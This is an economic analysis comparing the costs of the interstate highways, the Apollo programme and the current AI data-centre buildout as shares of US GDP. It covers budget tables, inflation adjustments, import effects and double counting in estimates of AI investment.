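No budget line shows what the interstate programme spent on safety, much of which was built into the roads' design. Interstates have no crossroads, keep opposing traffic apart and let vehicles join only at ramps. In the 1960s their death rate per mile driven was roughly half the national average. These design features also let traffic move faster, so nobody can say how much of the cost was for safety.

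Figures for all roads are a little more useful. In 1985 governments spent $5.3 billion on highway policing and safety, or 9% of all road spending, but the total does not separate policing from safety. The Highway Safety Act of 1966 authorised $100 million for state safety programmes in 1968, about 0.6% of road spending that year, and Congress often provided less than it had authorised.

Road spending does not explain why Congress regulated car safety in 1966, since it had peaked as a share of GDP eight years earlier. Road deaths had risen from about 36,000 in 1961 to 51,000 in 1966. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car makers of ignoring known dangers in their designs. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised at a televised Senate subcommittee hearing. Within six months Congress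 had passed two laws. One of them, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, let the federal government set safety standards for new cars, which soon included seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. The act regulated private manufacturers, which had received none of the interstate money.

Road design also changed after outsiders complained. In 1967 Joseph Linko, a television repairman from the Bronx, showed a House subcommittee photographs of rigid signposts and unprotected bridge pillars beside new highways. Engineers had regarded these roads as the safest in the country. Highway departments then began installing signposts that break away when hit and putting barriers in front of fixed objects.

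Highway money did help the federal government enforce safety standards. The Highway Safety Act required each state to run a safety programme that met federal standards, including one for motorcycle helmet laws, and a state that refused could lose 10% of its federal road-building money. By 1975, 47 states had helmet laws. When the Department of Transportation moved to penalise the remaining states, Congress removed the penalty in 1976, and more than 20 states repealed or weakened their helmet laws within a few years.

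## Apollo, a project paid for by annual vote

Apollo cost the United States $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973. Its yearly shares of GDP add up to 3.1%, about three times the total for the Manhattan Project and less than half the total for government spending on the interstates up to 1973. Apollo had no dedicated tax, so NASA had to ask Congress for the money every year, in public and in competition with the rest of the budget.

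### The bill, year by year

NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, but it gave only rounded totals. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019), Dreier rebuilt the yearly figures from NASA's old budget submissions, and his total came within 1.6% of NASA's. Dreier works on space policy for the Planetary Society, a non-profit that promotes space exploration.

He counted obligations, which are the contracts NASA signed in a year. Congress appropriates money before NASA can obligate it, and the cash goes out later. The table compares the obligations in his spreadsheet, *Project Apollo 1960*, with the budget Congress gave NASA each year, taken from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. The shares use GDP from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Total, Transactions* and federal spending from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical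 Tables*.

| Fiscal year | NASA budget ($bn) | Apollo ($bn) | Apollo, share of GDP | Apollo, share of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1961 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 1962 | 1.83 | 0.87 | 0.14% | 0.8% |
| 1963 | 3.67 | 2.00 | 0.31% | 1.8% |
| 1964 | 5.10 | 3.17 | 0.46% | 2.7% |
| 1965 | 5.25 | 3.20 | 0.43% | 2.7% |
| 1966 | 5.18 | 3.33 | 0.41% | 2.5% |
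| 1967 | 4.97 | 3.38 | 0.39% | 2.1% |
| 1968 | 4.59 | 3.01 | 0.32% | 1.7% |
| 1969 | 3.99 | 2.45 | 0.24% | 1.3% |
| 1970 | 3.75 | 1.93 | 0.18% | 1.0% |
| 1971 | 3.31 | 1.11 | 0.10% | 0.5% |
| 1972 | 3.31 | 0.78 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1973 | 3.41 | 0.18 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so dividing by calendar-year GDP makes the shares slightly too low. Apollo averaged 0.22% of GDP over the fourteen years, almost the same as the Manhattan Project's average over five.

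The peak year depends on the measure. Apollo's obligations were highest in 1967 in dollars. As a share of GDP, they were highest in 1964, when NASA was still building launch pads and a new centre in Houston. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the peak in 1966. That is correct both for rockets, spacecraft and missions alone and for the wider lunar effort that included Gemini, the two-man flights on which astronauts practised docking in orbit.

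Other totals for Apollo include different costs. The direct costs of rockets, spacecraft and missions came to $20.6 billion. Ground facilities, salaries and tracking stations added $5.2 billion in indirect costs, and including Gemini and the robotic Moon probes would bring the total to $28 billion. Stine compared Apollo with the Manhattan Project using a lower figure, $19.4 billion, from a table on NASA's history website. Dreier advises against using that table because it omits all the indirect costs and nearly $1 billion of the direct ones.

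The table's early years are the least reliable. American Spacecraft's *Appendix H*, which reproduces much of the same data, lists $160 million for Apollo in 1962, but $108 million of that was for re-entry and biomedical tests that, as far as Dreier can tell, never took place under Apollo. The table also leaves out the Saturn rockets for that year. Dreier's own figure for 1962, including rockets and construction, is $870 million.

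### From $189 billion to $309 billion

Writers who agree on the $25.8 billion still disagree about its value today. BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* gives about $189 billion in 2025 dollars, and the Planetary Society gives $309 billion. The second row of this table is this report's own calculation from the yearly figures above, and the last three rows are from the Planetary Society.

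| What the figure counts | Method | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| All of Apollo | Consumer prices, as if NASA had spent everything in 1973 | $189bn |
| All of Apollo | Consumer prices, year by year | about $247bn |
| Direct costs only | NASA's own price index, year by year | $249bn |
| All of Apollo | NASA's own price index, year by year | $309bn |
| Apollo, Gemini and robotic probes | NASA's own price index, year by year | $338bn |

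BGR's figure is about 7.3 times $25.8 billion, and consumer prices have risen by the same factor since 1973. But NASA had obligated three-quarters of the money by the middle of 1968, when a dollar bought considerably more than it did in 1973. Correcting for this adds nearly $60 billion. Switching to NASA's New Start Index, which tracks the cost of aerospace projects, adds about $60 billion more.

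Dreier prefers the NASA index, and his case is strong for estimating what NASA would pay to run Apollo again. But the index also rises when the aerospace industry becomes more expensive, so it is a poor choice for comparing Apollo with projects in other industries. TechRadar's comparison has this weakness, because the top of its $250–300 billion range for Apollo is close to the NASA-index figure, while its $36 billion for the Manhattan Project uses consumer prices.

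The total also depends on the base year. The Planetary Society (2019) announced its reconstruction with a total of $264 billion in 2019 dollars, and six years of inflation account for most of the rise to $309 billion. Older estimates also need adjusting for inflation. For example, the Congressional Budget Office's $170 billion, quoted in Moon Hoax Debunked's *The true cost of Apollo* (2017), is in 2005 dollars.

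Apollo's cost scaled by its share of GDP is much higher and goes out of date even faster. Dreier's spreadsheet gives $655 billion, or 3.1% of 2020 GDP. The same share of today's $30.5 trillion economy would be about $950 billion. MeasuringWorth's figure of $652 billion, scaled up from NASA's 1966 estimate of $22.7 billion, also uses an older, smaller GDP.

### Whose 0.7%, and whose 4.4%

Tunguz's table lists Apollo at 0.7% of GDP and $59 billion in 1966. NASA as a whole spent $5.93 billion that fiscal year, which was 0.73% of GDP and, because consumer prices have since risen almost tenfold, equals about $59 billion today. Both of his figures therefore cover the whole agency, which was also flying Gemini, launching weather satellites and planetary probes, and doing research on aircraft.

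Apollo alone cost 0.41% of GDP in 1966, or 0.36% without the ground facilities and salaries. The 0.41% is equivalent to about $33 billion today when adjusted for consumer prices, or $125 billion when taken as the same share of today's GDP, compared with the $210 billion that Tunguz's percentage implies.

The best-known figure for Apollo, over 4% of the federal budget, has the same problem, because it covers all of NASA. The U.S. Government Printing Office puts NASA's share at 4.4% for 1966. CBS News' *Apollo 11* correctly gives the figure as NASA's and adds that the agency took 6.6% of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. Apollo alone took 2.5% of the whole budget that year, or 2.2% on the narrower count, which matches Stine's figure.

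The size of the gap between NASA's spending and Apollo's depends on whether overheads are counted. In 1967, Apollo accounted for 58% of NASA's obligations in direct costs and 67% with overheads included. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) states that Apollo never took more than 60% of NASA's effort, which is true only of direct costs.

After these corrections, the three public projects peaked at almost the same share of GDP, between 0.4% and 0.5%. Tunguz's table puts them at 0.7% to 2.0%.

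### Rockets that flew once

NASA spent most of Apollo's money on things it used up. Saturn rockets cost $9.4 billion and spacecraft $8.3 billion, together 69% of the total. Mission operations and support took 11%, and running the centres and the tracking network took another 13%. Building facilities cost $1.8 billion, or 7%, compared with about 73% for plant in the Manhattan Project's accounts.

NASA had obligated 95% of Apollo's construction funding by the end of the 1965 fiscal year. According to NASA's *FY1967 Budget Estimates Volume 3 Construction of Facilities*, the budget for building human spaceflight facilities fell from $199.8 million in 1965 to $21.4 million in 1966. Some of these facilities have lasted for decades, including the Florida complex from which NASA still launches Moon rockets.

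None of Apollo's rockets or spacecraft flew twice. NASA ordered fifteen Saturn V rockets, the type that carried astronauts to the Moon, and launched thirteen. Each one fell into the sea, burned up or stayed in space. Only the cone-shaped command module came back from a landing mission. National accountants might still count much of this spending as investment, because American GDP statistics have treated research and development as a capital asset since 2013. But by 1973 the program had left mainly knowledge, buildings and a few spare rockets.

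A railway company that ran out of investors could keep running trains on its existing track and fund itself from fares. Apollo had no revenue, and each landing needed another rocket and spacecraft as well as the staff to fly them. Even in 1971, after NASA had paid for most of the hardware, the programme needed $1.1 billion. It could therefore end simply because nobody requested more money. In 1973, NASA reported in its budget proposal that Apollo had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required."

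### The annual vote

On 25 May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon within the decade. He said it would be better not to start than to stop halfway. He estimated that the space programme would need an extra $531 million in the first year and $7–9 billion over five years. Apollo alone cost $12.6 billion over those five years.

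Congress quickly agreed to fund Apollo. The first request for the project in the 1962 budget, made before Kennedy's speech, was $29.5 million, and the final appropriation was $160 million, according to Apollo Explorer's *Appendix 5*. But no Congress could commit the next one to pay. Each year, NASA's request went to the President's budget office, then to the House and Senate space committees for an act authorising the programmes, and then to the appropriations committees for the money.

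Apollo usually came through this process well. For the 1968 fiscal year NASA asked for $2,546.5 million for the programme. The authorisation act allowed $2,521.5 million and the appropriation provided $2,496 million, 2% less than the request. Congress made deeper cuts elsewhere in the agency. It cut NASA's total request by $517 million, or about a tenth, according to Apollo Explorer's copy of *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, an official NASA history. Space science lost 22%, and a planned Mars mission called Voyager lost all its money. Apollo Applications, a plan to use leftover Apollo hardware for longer missions, lost 31%.

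The White House sometimes cut more than Congress did. NASA asked for $5.58 billion for 1967, which President Johnson reduced to $5.012 billion and Congress to $4.968 billion, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. Johnson therefore made 93% of the cut. He was paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes. When he signed the 1968 authorisation, he accepted the cuts and said that the country had to distinguish "the necessary" from "the desirable".

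NASA's budget peaked in 1965 and had fallen by 24% by the 1969 fiscal year, which ended sixteen days before Apollo 11 took off. Politics explains only part of the fall. In a foreword to the official data book, George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, attributes the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's move from development into operations. Spending on rockets and spacecraft normally peaks before the flights begin. The cuts mostly affected what would follow Apollo. In August 1968, eleven months before the first landing, James Webb, the head of NASA, limited production of the Saturn V Moon rocket to the fifteen already on order.

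NASA itself cancelled the last three planned missions. It dropped Apollo 20 in January 1970 to free a Saturn V for the Skylab space station. That September it dropped two more to try to protect money for future projects. Cancelling those two saved only around $40 million in that year's budget, because NASA already had the rockets and spacecraft. The final mission, Apollo 17, flew in December 1972.

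Congress also used the annual appropriation to set conditions on Apollo, which it never had the chance to do with the Manhattan Project. In September 1963 Kennedy suggested at the United Nations that the Americans and Soviets might go to the Moon together. Congress responded with a clause in NASA's appropriation that barred spending on a joint landing with another country unless Congress consented.

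Public opinion constrained Apollo less than it seems in hindsight. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 58% of respondents opposed going to the Moon when told it might cost $40 billion. The historian Roger Launius, who later reviewed polls from the whole decade, found that most Americans usually thought Apollo was not worth the cost, except around the first landing in 1969. In September 1963, Kennedy feared that the programme would hurt his re-election, the space historian John Logsdon told CBS News. Yet Congress never refused to pay for the landing itself. One likely reason is that 90% of NASA's spending went to outside contractors by 1962, so many members had Apollo jobs in their districts.

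People have also consistently overestimated the cost. Moon Hoax Debunked cites a 1997 poll in which Americans thought NASA received 20% of the federal budget. Its share was less than 1% that year and has never reached 5%.

### Reliability, and the fire

NASA worked hard to make Apollo reliable before anyone flew. It designed for a 99% chance that a landing mission would succeed and a 99.9% chance that the crew would survive. The F-1 engine, five of which powered the first stage of the Saturn V, was prone to violent pressure waves, so engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to check that the flames would settle. They fired full-size engines or their main components about 2,000 times while solving the problem. NASA also built backups for important systems and flew the Saturn rockets without crews first.

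The worst accident happened on the ground on 27 January 1967, while Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside the first Apollo spacecraft due to carry a crew. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, as it had on earlier spacecraft. A fire started, probably from an electrical fault, and spread through nylon netting and other materials that burn fiercely in oxygen. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut, and all three men died before technicians could open it.

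Nobody had classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. In 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Apollo programme director, had already sent the spacecraft's maker, North American Aviation, a harsh review of its management and workmanship. Thomas Baron, an inspector at the company, compiled a long list of faults, and the company dismissed him shortly before the fire.

NASA's own review board, led by the director of one of the agency's research centres, reported after ten weeks. It could not identify the exact spark that started the fire, but it blamed the oxygen, the flammable materials, vulnerable wiring and plumbing, and the lack of any quick way out. House and Senate committees held public hearings, where Senator Walter Mondale's questioning revealed the existence of the Phillips review, which NASA had not shown to Congress. The Senate committee later said that NASA should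 have told it about the review. Congress used that year's authorisation act to create the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who still review NASA's safety. The panel could advise NASA but not stop a launch.

North American replaced the head of its Apollo work under pressure from NASA, and engineers redesigned the command module. They gave it a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed most of the flammable material, protected the wiring, and replaced pure oxygen on the launch pad with a mixture containing 40% nitrogen. The first crewed flight slipped twenty months, from February 1967 to October 1968. The landing probably slipped by less, since the lunar module was already running late.

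The cost of the redesign after the fire is hard to find in the accounts. *The true cost of reaching the moon*, on the enthusiast's site Apollo11Space, reports that the estimate for the whole programme rose by $472 million, or 2%, from $22.718 billion in 1966 to $23.190 billion in May 1967. There is no evidence that the fire caused all of the increase. Spending on the command module and its attached service module, where most of the changes took place, fell from $613 million in 1966 to $533 million in 1967 and $393 million in 1968. Development was winding down at the same time, which hides the cost of the repairs.

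Reliability appears in only one line of the Apollo budget, the item for "integration, reliability, & checkout" in American Spacecraft's table. It came to about $282 million from 1964 to 1969, or 1.8% of the direct costs listed for those years. It roughly doubled after the fire, from $34 million in 1966 to $67 million in 1968. The item doesn't measure the share of Apollo's spending that went to safety, because it includes work to confirm that the parts fitted together and leaves out the backup systems, engine tests and hatch, whose costs are in the budgets for rockets and spacecraft.

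The total depends heavily on what counts as safety spending. NASA launched two Saturn V rockets without astronauts before putting a crew on the third, and each rocket cost over $100 million to build. Including the first two would add over $200 million and nearly double the total, but NASA would have needed test flights even for a rocket that carried only cargo.

### The government as customer

NASA wrote the specifications for its Moon rocket and was the only customer. Van Nimmen and colleagues explain that it wanted enough expertise of its own to design projects and supervise contractors, so that the equipment would be reliable from early in development. This gave it control that Parliament never had over Victorian railway companies. A contractor that cut corners risked its next contract, although before the Apollo 1 fire NASA had written a damning review of the contractor's work and still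 accepted the spacecraft.

For some products the government was almost the whole market. Integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one chip, were new and expensive in the early 1960s, and few commercial firms wanted them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology chose them for Apollo's guidance computer because they saved weight and using one simple type throughout made testing easier. By a common estimate, the computer took about 60% of the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1963. The economist John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) gives these figures for the American industry, with military and space use counted as the government share.

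| Year | Output ($m) | Average price | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | $31.60 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | $3.32 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | $2.33 | 37% |

Dividing the value of output by price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Apollo was an important early customer, but from the mid-1960s the Air Force bought more for its Minuteman II missile.

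The sums were small by Apollo's standards. The chip industry's entire output in 1963 was worth half of the $32 million that NASA obligated that year for Apollo's guidance and navigation. As the first large buyer, the government had far more influence over chipmakers than its spending would suggest, because they had to meet its reliability tests or find other customers, and in 1963 there were hardly any. That influence faded as prices fell and computer makers began to buy. Government purchases grew from $4 million in 1962 to about $115 million in 1968, while its share of the market fell by nearly two-thirds.

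## How large the AI buildout is

NASA's budget records show what Apollo cost each year, but no single set of accounts covers AI investment. Published estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from 0.5% to 5% of American GDP. They differ mainly in what they include. The lowest covers only data centres, while the highest covers nearly everything American businesses spent on computers and software.

### What the hyperscalers report

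Most headlines start with the hyperscalers' capital spending, because the companies publish it every quarter. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the five hyperscalers' spending at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projects more than $800 billion for 2026. McKinsey Global Institute's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* gives $436 billion for 2025, which is 1.4% of GDP, the same share that Slok found. American GDP is now about $33 trillion a year, so $800 billion would be 2.4%.

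Planned spending for 2026 has risen during the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the plans that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta give their investors. The total was about $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. The top of the range fell slightly in October because Microsoft expected late delivery of capacity it buys from other firms. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. At their 2026 rate, they would take about fifteen months to spend $950 billion, Apollo's share-scaled cost.

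Fitzgerald's figures also give reason to doubt the $500 billion that Tunguz's table lists for AI in 2024. The four companies spent about $250 billion that year, or 0.9% of GDP. Tunguz may have counted many more firms, but $500 billion is closer to what the hyperscalers spent in 2025.

The total rises quickly as more companies are counted. The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud providers to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The 2026 sum would equal 2.9% of American GDP, but four of the nine companies are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu), so that percentage doesn't measure the share of the American economy going to the buildout.

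### From a worldwide total to an American one

The same problem affects the figures for American companies, though less obviously. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put their spending on computing clusters at $670 billion this year, "about 2 percent of U.S. GDP". The companies build all over the world, so part of that money is spent outside the American economy. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. Epoch AI assumes a higher American share, 70%, for the hyperscalers' own spending when it estimates how much they spend on networking equipment.

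Company totals also include spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's total covers warehouses and a delivery network as well as data centres. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of its $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. If that proportion held all year, about $77 billion of Amazon's capital spending would fall outside AWS, which is a little over 0.2% of GDP and about the same as Apollo's average share. AWS also does more than AI. Carpinelli and colleagues think conventional services such as web hosting still bring in most cloud revenue.

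The table applies these corrections in turn to the four companies' plans for 2026, starting from the midpoint of the range. The last row uses Harvard economist Jason Furman's estimate, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), that the United States imports 75% of what goes into the buildout.

| What the figure counts | 2026 ($bn) | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending, worldwide | 730 | 2.2% |
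| The same, without Amazon's other businesses | 653 | 2.0% |
| The part spent in the United States, at 70% | 457 | 1.4% |
| The part that pays for American output, at 25% | 114 | 0.3% |

These calculations are rough. If only half the money stayed in the United States, the third row would fall to 1.0%. The size of each step matters more than the order. Removing foreign sites lowers the figure by 0.6 points of GDP and removing imports lowers it by another full point, while removing Amazon's warehouses lowers it by only 0.2.

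Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note, warn that hyperscalers' capital spending could also increasingly understate the buildout, because they are leasing more data centres that other companies build. Meta, for example, has agreed to fund 20% of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, then rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Its partners are funding the other $33 billion, which a total based on Meta's capital spending would miss until the leases start.

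### What national statistics capture

National statistics avoid the geographical problem because they cover investment inside the United States, whoever pays for it. But they have no separate category for AI. The Census Bureau publishes spending on data-centre construction, which excludes the machines that make up most of a data centre's value. The government's figures for investment in computers include those machines, but they also include office laptops.

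According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, spending on data-centre buildings, computing hardware and networking came to 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Juniewicz's estimate of AI spending for the same quarter is lower, at 0.8%, because it counts only computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend. About 0.6 points of the 1.4% evidently went on computers that businesses would have bought anyway.

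Nobody can observe that trend line, and it could be too high or too low. If offices are replacing laptops faster for reasons unrelated to AI, the AI figure includes some of that spending. If companies are cutting other technology spending to pay for AI, the AI figure is too low. Soto and colleagues add that the estimate will become less reliable over time, as more changes unrelated to AI contribute to the gap between the old trend and actual spending.

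Furman uses the same years for his trend but includes all communications equipment. He puts the buildout at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, with 1.3 percentage points of that above the trend. His figures are for the third quarter of 2026, half a year later than Epoch AI's, and spending grew fast over that time.

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, made a rough estimate of data-centre investment. They assumed that equipment costs three times as much as the building that houses it, so they multiplied construction spending by four. The result was 0.5% of GDP in 2025. Adding factories for chips and other electronics raised it to 1%.

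| What the figure counts | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their equipment (Aldasoro and colleagues) | 2025 | 0.5% |
| The same, plus electronics factories | Mid-2025 | 1.0% |
| Computers, networking and data-centre buildings, above trend (Juniewicz) | Early 2026 | 0.8% |
| The same, with no trend subtracted (Epoch AI) | Early 2026 | 1.4% |
| Computers, communications equipment and data-centre buildings, above trend (Furman) | Autumn 2026 | 1.3% |
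| The same, with no trend subtracted | Autumn 2026 | 2.5% |
| All IT equipment, software and electronics factories (Aldasoro and colleagues) | Mid-2025 | 5% |

Software explains most of the difference between the figures in the middle and at the bottom of the table. Software development accounts for over $750 billion of the Apricitas total, which is more than $1 trillion a year, or 3.5% of GDP. A growing share of that $750 billion is spent on training AI models and building them into other products, but the $750 billion also includes spending on payroll systems and video games.

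Furman's 1.3% is the best of these figures to compare with the interstate highways, because Furman tries to isolate one project, just as the highway accounts separate interstates from county roads. It is more than two and a half times the interstates' peak of 0.5%, about three times the peaks of Apollo and the Manhattan Project, and about a quarter of the American railroads' share in 1871.

### Counting one computer twice

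AI companies buy a great deal from each other, which makes it easy to count the same dollar more than once. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the labs that develop AI models build some of their computing power and buy or lease the rest from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

According to Carpinelli and colleagues, a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling, and a cloud company can rent it out for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. If an AI lab raises $6.6 million from investors and spends it on a year's rent, adding the investment in the lab, the lab's computing bill and the cloud company's capital spending gives $17.7 million. But installing the rack cost only about $4.5 million, which the cloud company earns back from the rent.

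How GDP counts the rent depends on what the lab did with the rack. If the lab trained a new model and recorded the cost as research, national accountants count the rent as investment. If it used the rack to answer questions for a car manufacturer, the rent is an intermediate cost and reaches GDP only through the price of the cars. GDP can include both the rack and the training run because it measures output before subtracting the wear on machines. But an estimate of how much the country has put into AI should not add the two, since the cost of the training run already includes a payment for the rack. The Apricitas total probably contains some of this overlap, because it combines computers with software development, but nobody has published enough detail to say how much.

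Leases can also cause double counting. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. If a developer built the leased site, adding the developer's construction spending to Amazon's total would count the building twice.

### Rebuilding the Brookings estimate

The Wall Street Journal based its claim about the biggest bet in American history on Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 3.63% of GDP. The calculation starts with the cost of one data-centre campus that draws 200 megawatts of electricity. About a sixth of the power goes to cooling and other overheads, which leaves enough for some 1,170 racks of chips. The racks cost about $4 million each, or $4.7 billion in all, and other computing equipment brings that to $5.6 billion. The building costs another $2.2 billion and the additional power infrastructure $0.4 billion.

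| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One 200-megawatt campus | $5.6bn + $2.2bn + $0.4bn | $8.2bn |
| One gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) | $8.2bn × 5 | $41bn |
| Capacity finished by 2032 | 183 gigawatts × $41bn | $7.5tn |
| Spending by 2032 on capacity finished later | $10.3tn − $7.5tn | $2.8tn |
| Average per year, 2025–2032 | $10.3tn ÷ 8 | $1.29tn |
| Share of GDP | $1.29tn ÷ $35.5tn | 3.63% |

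The $35.5 trillion in the last row is the average GDP that the published percentage implies. The later projects total 118 gigawatts and would cost $4.8 trillion to complete, so the estimate assumes that builders will spend nearly three-fifths of that sum before 2033.

Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft used a simpler calculation and got a lower share, 2.8% of GDP. It multiplied 200 gigawatts by the same $41 billion per gigawatt to get $8.2 trillion, then spread that over eight years. It assumed that GDP would grow by 5% a year from $30.5 trillion in 2025, which gives an average of $36.4 trillion.

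The estimated share of GDP rose by almost a third between the two drafts, even though the capacity Van Nieuwerburgh expected by 2032 fell from 200 gigawatts to 183. The lower capacity alone would have reduced the share to 2.6%, and the cost per gigawatt did not change. The estimate rose because of the $2.8 trillion for projects that will still be under construction at the end of 2032, which brings the share to about 3.5% on the March assumptions about GDP. The last tenth of a point comes from a slightly smaller GDP or a different way of averaging. Including unfinished projects is reasonable, because the railroad and highway figures also count money in the year that builders spent it.

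The cost per gigawatt is uncertain too. Carpinelli and colleagues put the price of a complete installed rack at $4.5 million, so the same campus of 1,170 racks would cost $5.3 billion, a third less than $8.2 billion. Their price is for an earlier generation of chips, which explains some of the gap. At the lower cost, the yearly average would be 2.3% of GDP, about the same as Van Nieuwerburgh's average for the railroads. But Carollo and colleagues report that prices for memory chips and other data-centre parts have risen, and a 10% increase in the cost per gigawatt would raise the average to 4%.

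The physical scale is another reason for caution. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that a 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. At that rate, 183 gigawatts of capacity would use as much as about 155 million households, more than the country has. According to the March draft, the United States had about 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and another 36 under construction.

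### A forecast beside finished booms

Most of the $10.3 trillion has not been spent yet. The hyperscalers' worldwide spending in 2025 and 2026 comes to about $1.2 trillion. Even if all of that counted towards the total, the remaining $9.1 trillion would require spending $1.5 trillion a year for six years, which is nearly twice the 2026 level and about 4% of GDP.

Van Nieuwerburgh compares this projection with what builders actually spent on railroads, highways and telecommunications. The railroad average and the 1996–2003 telecom average both include slumps, while the AI period includes none, though the railroad figures have other problems. If builders finished and paid for only half of the projected AI investment, as happened with the railway mileage that Parliament authorised in the 1840s, AI would average 1.8% of GDP, below the American railroads but still above telecom.

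Recent forecasts of AI spending, however, have been too low. Carpinelli and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most forecasts of large technology companies' AI spending in 2025 were between $300 billion and $350 billion, while the hyperscalers' total capital spending exceeded $400 billion. Aldasoro and colleagues cited scenarios in which spending on data centres would reach between 0.8% and 1.3% of GDP in about five years. By Furman's somewhat wider measure, spending above trend had reached 1.3% of GDP before the end of 2026. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would be about 2.9% of GDP. That would still be below the pace needed to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's total.

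People repeating the forecast can easily confuse averages with peaks. A Columbia Business School summary describes the 2.8% in the March draft as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak", but the draft compares it with a railroad average. The railroads' peak share was about 5.5%, almost twice as high.

### Why 2.5% of GDP adds only 0.3%

In November, Furman estimated that data-centre building has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, although the spending is equal to 2.5% of GDP. His estimate is lower because he counts only spending above the earlier trend, which is 1.3% of GDP, and then adjusts for imports.

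GDP leaves out imports, so when a company installs a server from Taiwan, the server's price is added as investment and subtracted as an import. Furman assumes that the United States imports about 90% of the computers for the buildout, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of what goes into construction. At those rates, about $5.3 billion of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus goes abroad, so the campus adds $8.2 billion to investment but only about $2.9 billion to GDP.

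Computers make up more of Furman's total than of that campus, and he puts imports at 75% overall. So about 1 point of the 1.3% goes on imports and 0.3 points on American output. Furman also used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the indirect effects. Builders and suppliers spend their extra income, which raises GDP, while the Fed keeps interest rates higher, which discourages house-building and other investment. In his results these effects roughly offset each other, so the boost to GDP stays close to 0.3%. He warns that trade data suggest an even higher import share, which would make the boost smaller.

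The rise in technology share prices has added about as much again, because people spend more when their investments gain value. Furman estimates that this brings the total effect to 0.6% of GDP. Neither figure includes productivity gains from using AI.

Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, found a larger effect earlier. They estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 points higher than if spending had followed its 2011–2022 trend. But they also counted power plants, software and research, and Americans produce much more of those at home.

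Import figures may understate what Americans earn from the boom. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and Taiwanese factories make them. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that official statistics may miss some of the income from such designs if companies do not fully record it as exports. They also expect the balance to change as data centres open. A fully used rack earns back its cost in about a year at current prices, so sales of computing and AI services could soon add as much to GDP as the building work does.

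The most dramatic headlines have been about a third quantity, AI's contribution to economic growth. Growth measures only the change from one period to the next, so a small part of the economy can account for most of it. If an economy worth $100 grows by 55 cents and 50 of those come from computers, then computers accounted for about 91% of the growth. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of growth. Furman added that the economy would probably have grown without that investment, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports and found that the sector accounted for only about 20% of growth over the first nine months of 2025.

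The pattern was even stronger in the third quarter of 2026, when investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). But *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn on Econbrowser, found that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. The calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which relies much more on American labour and materials.

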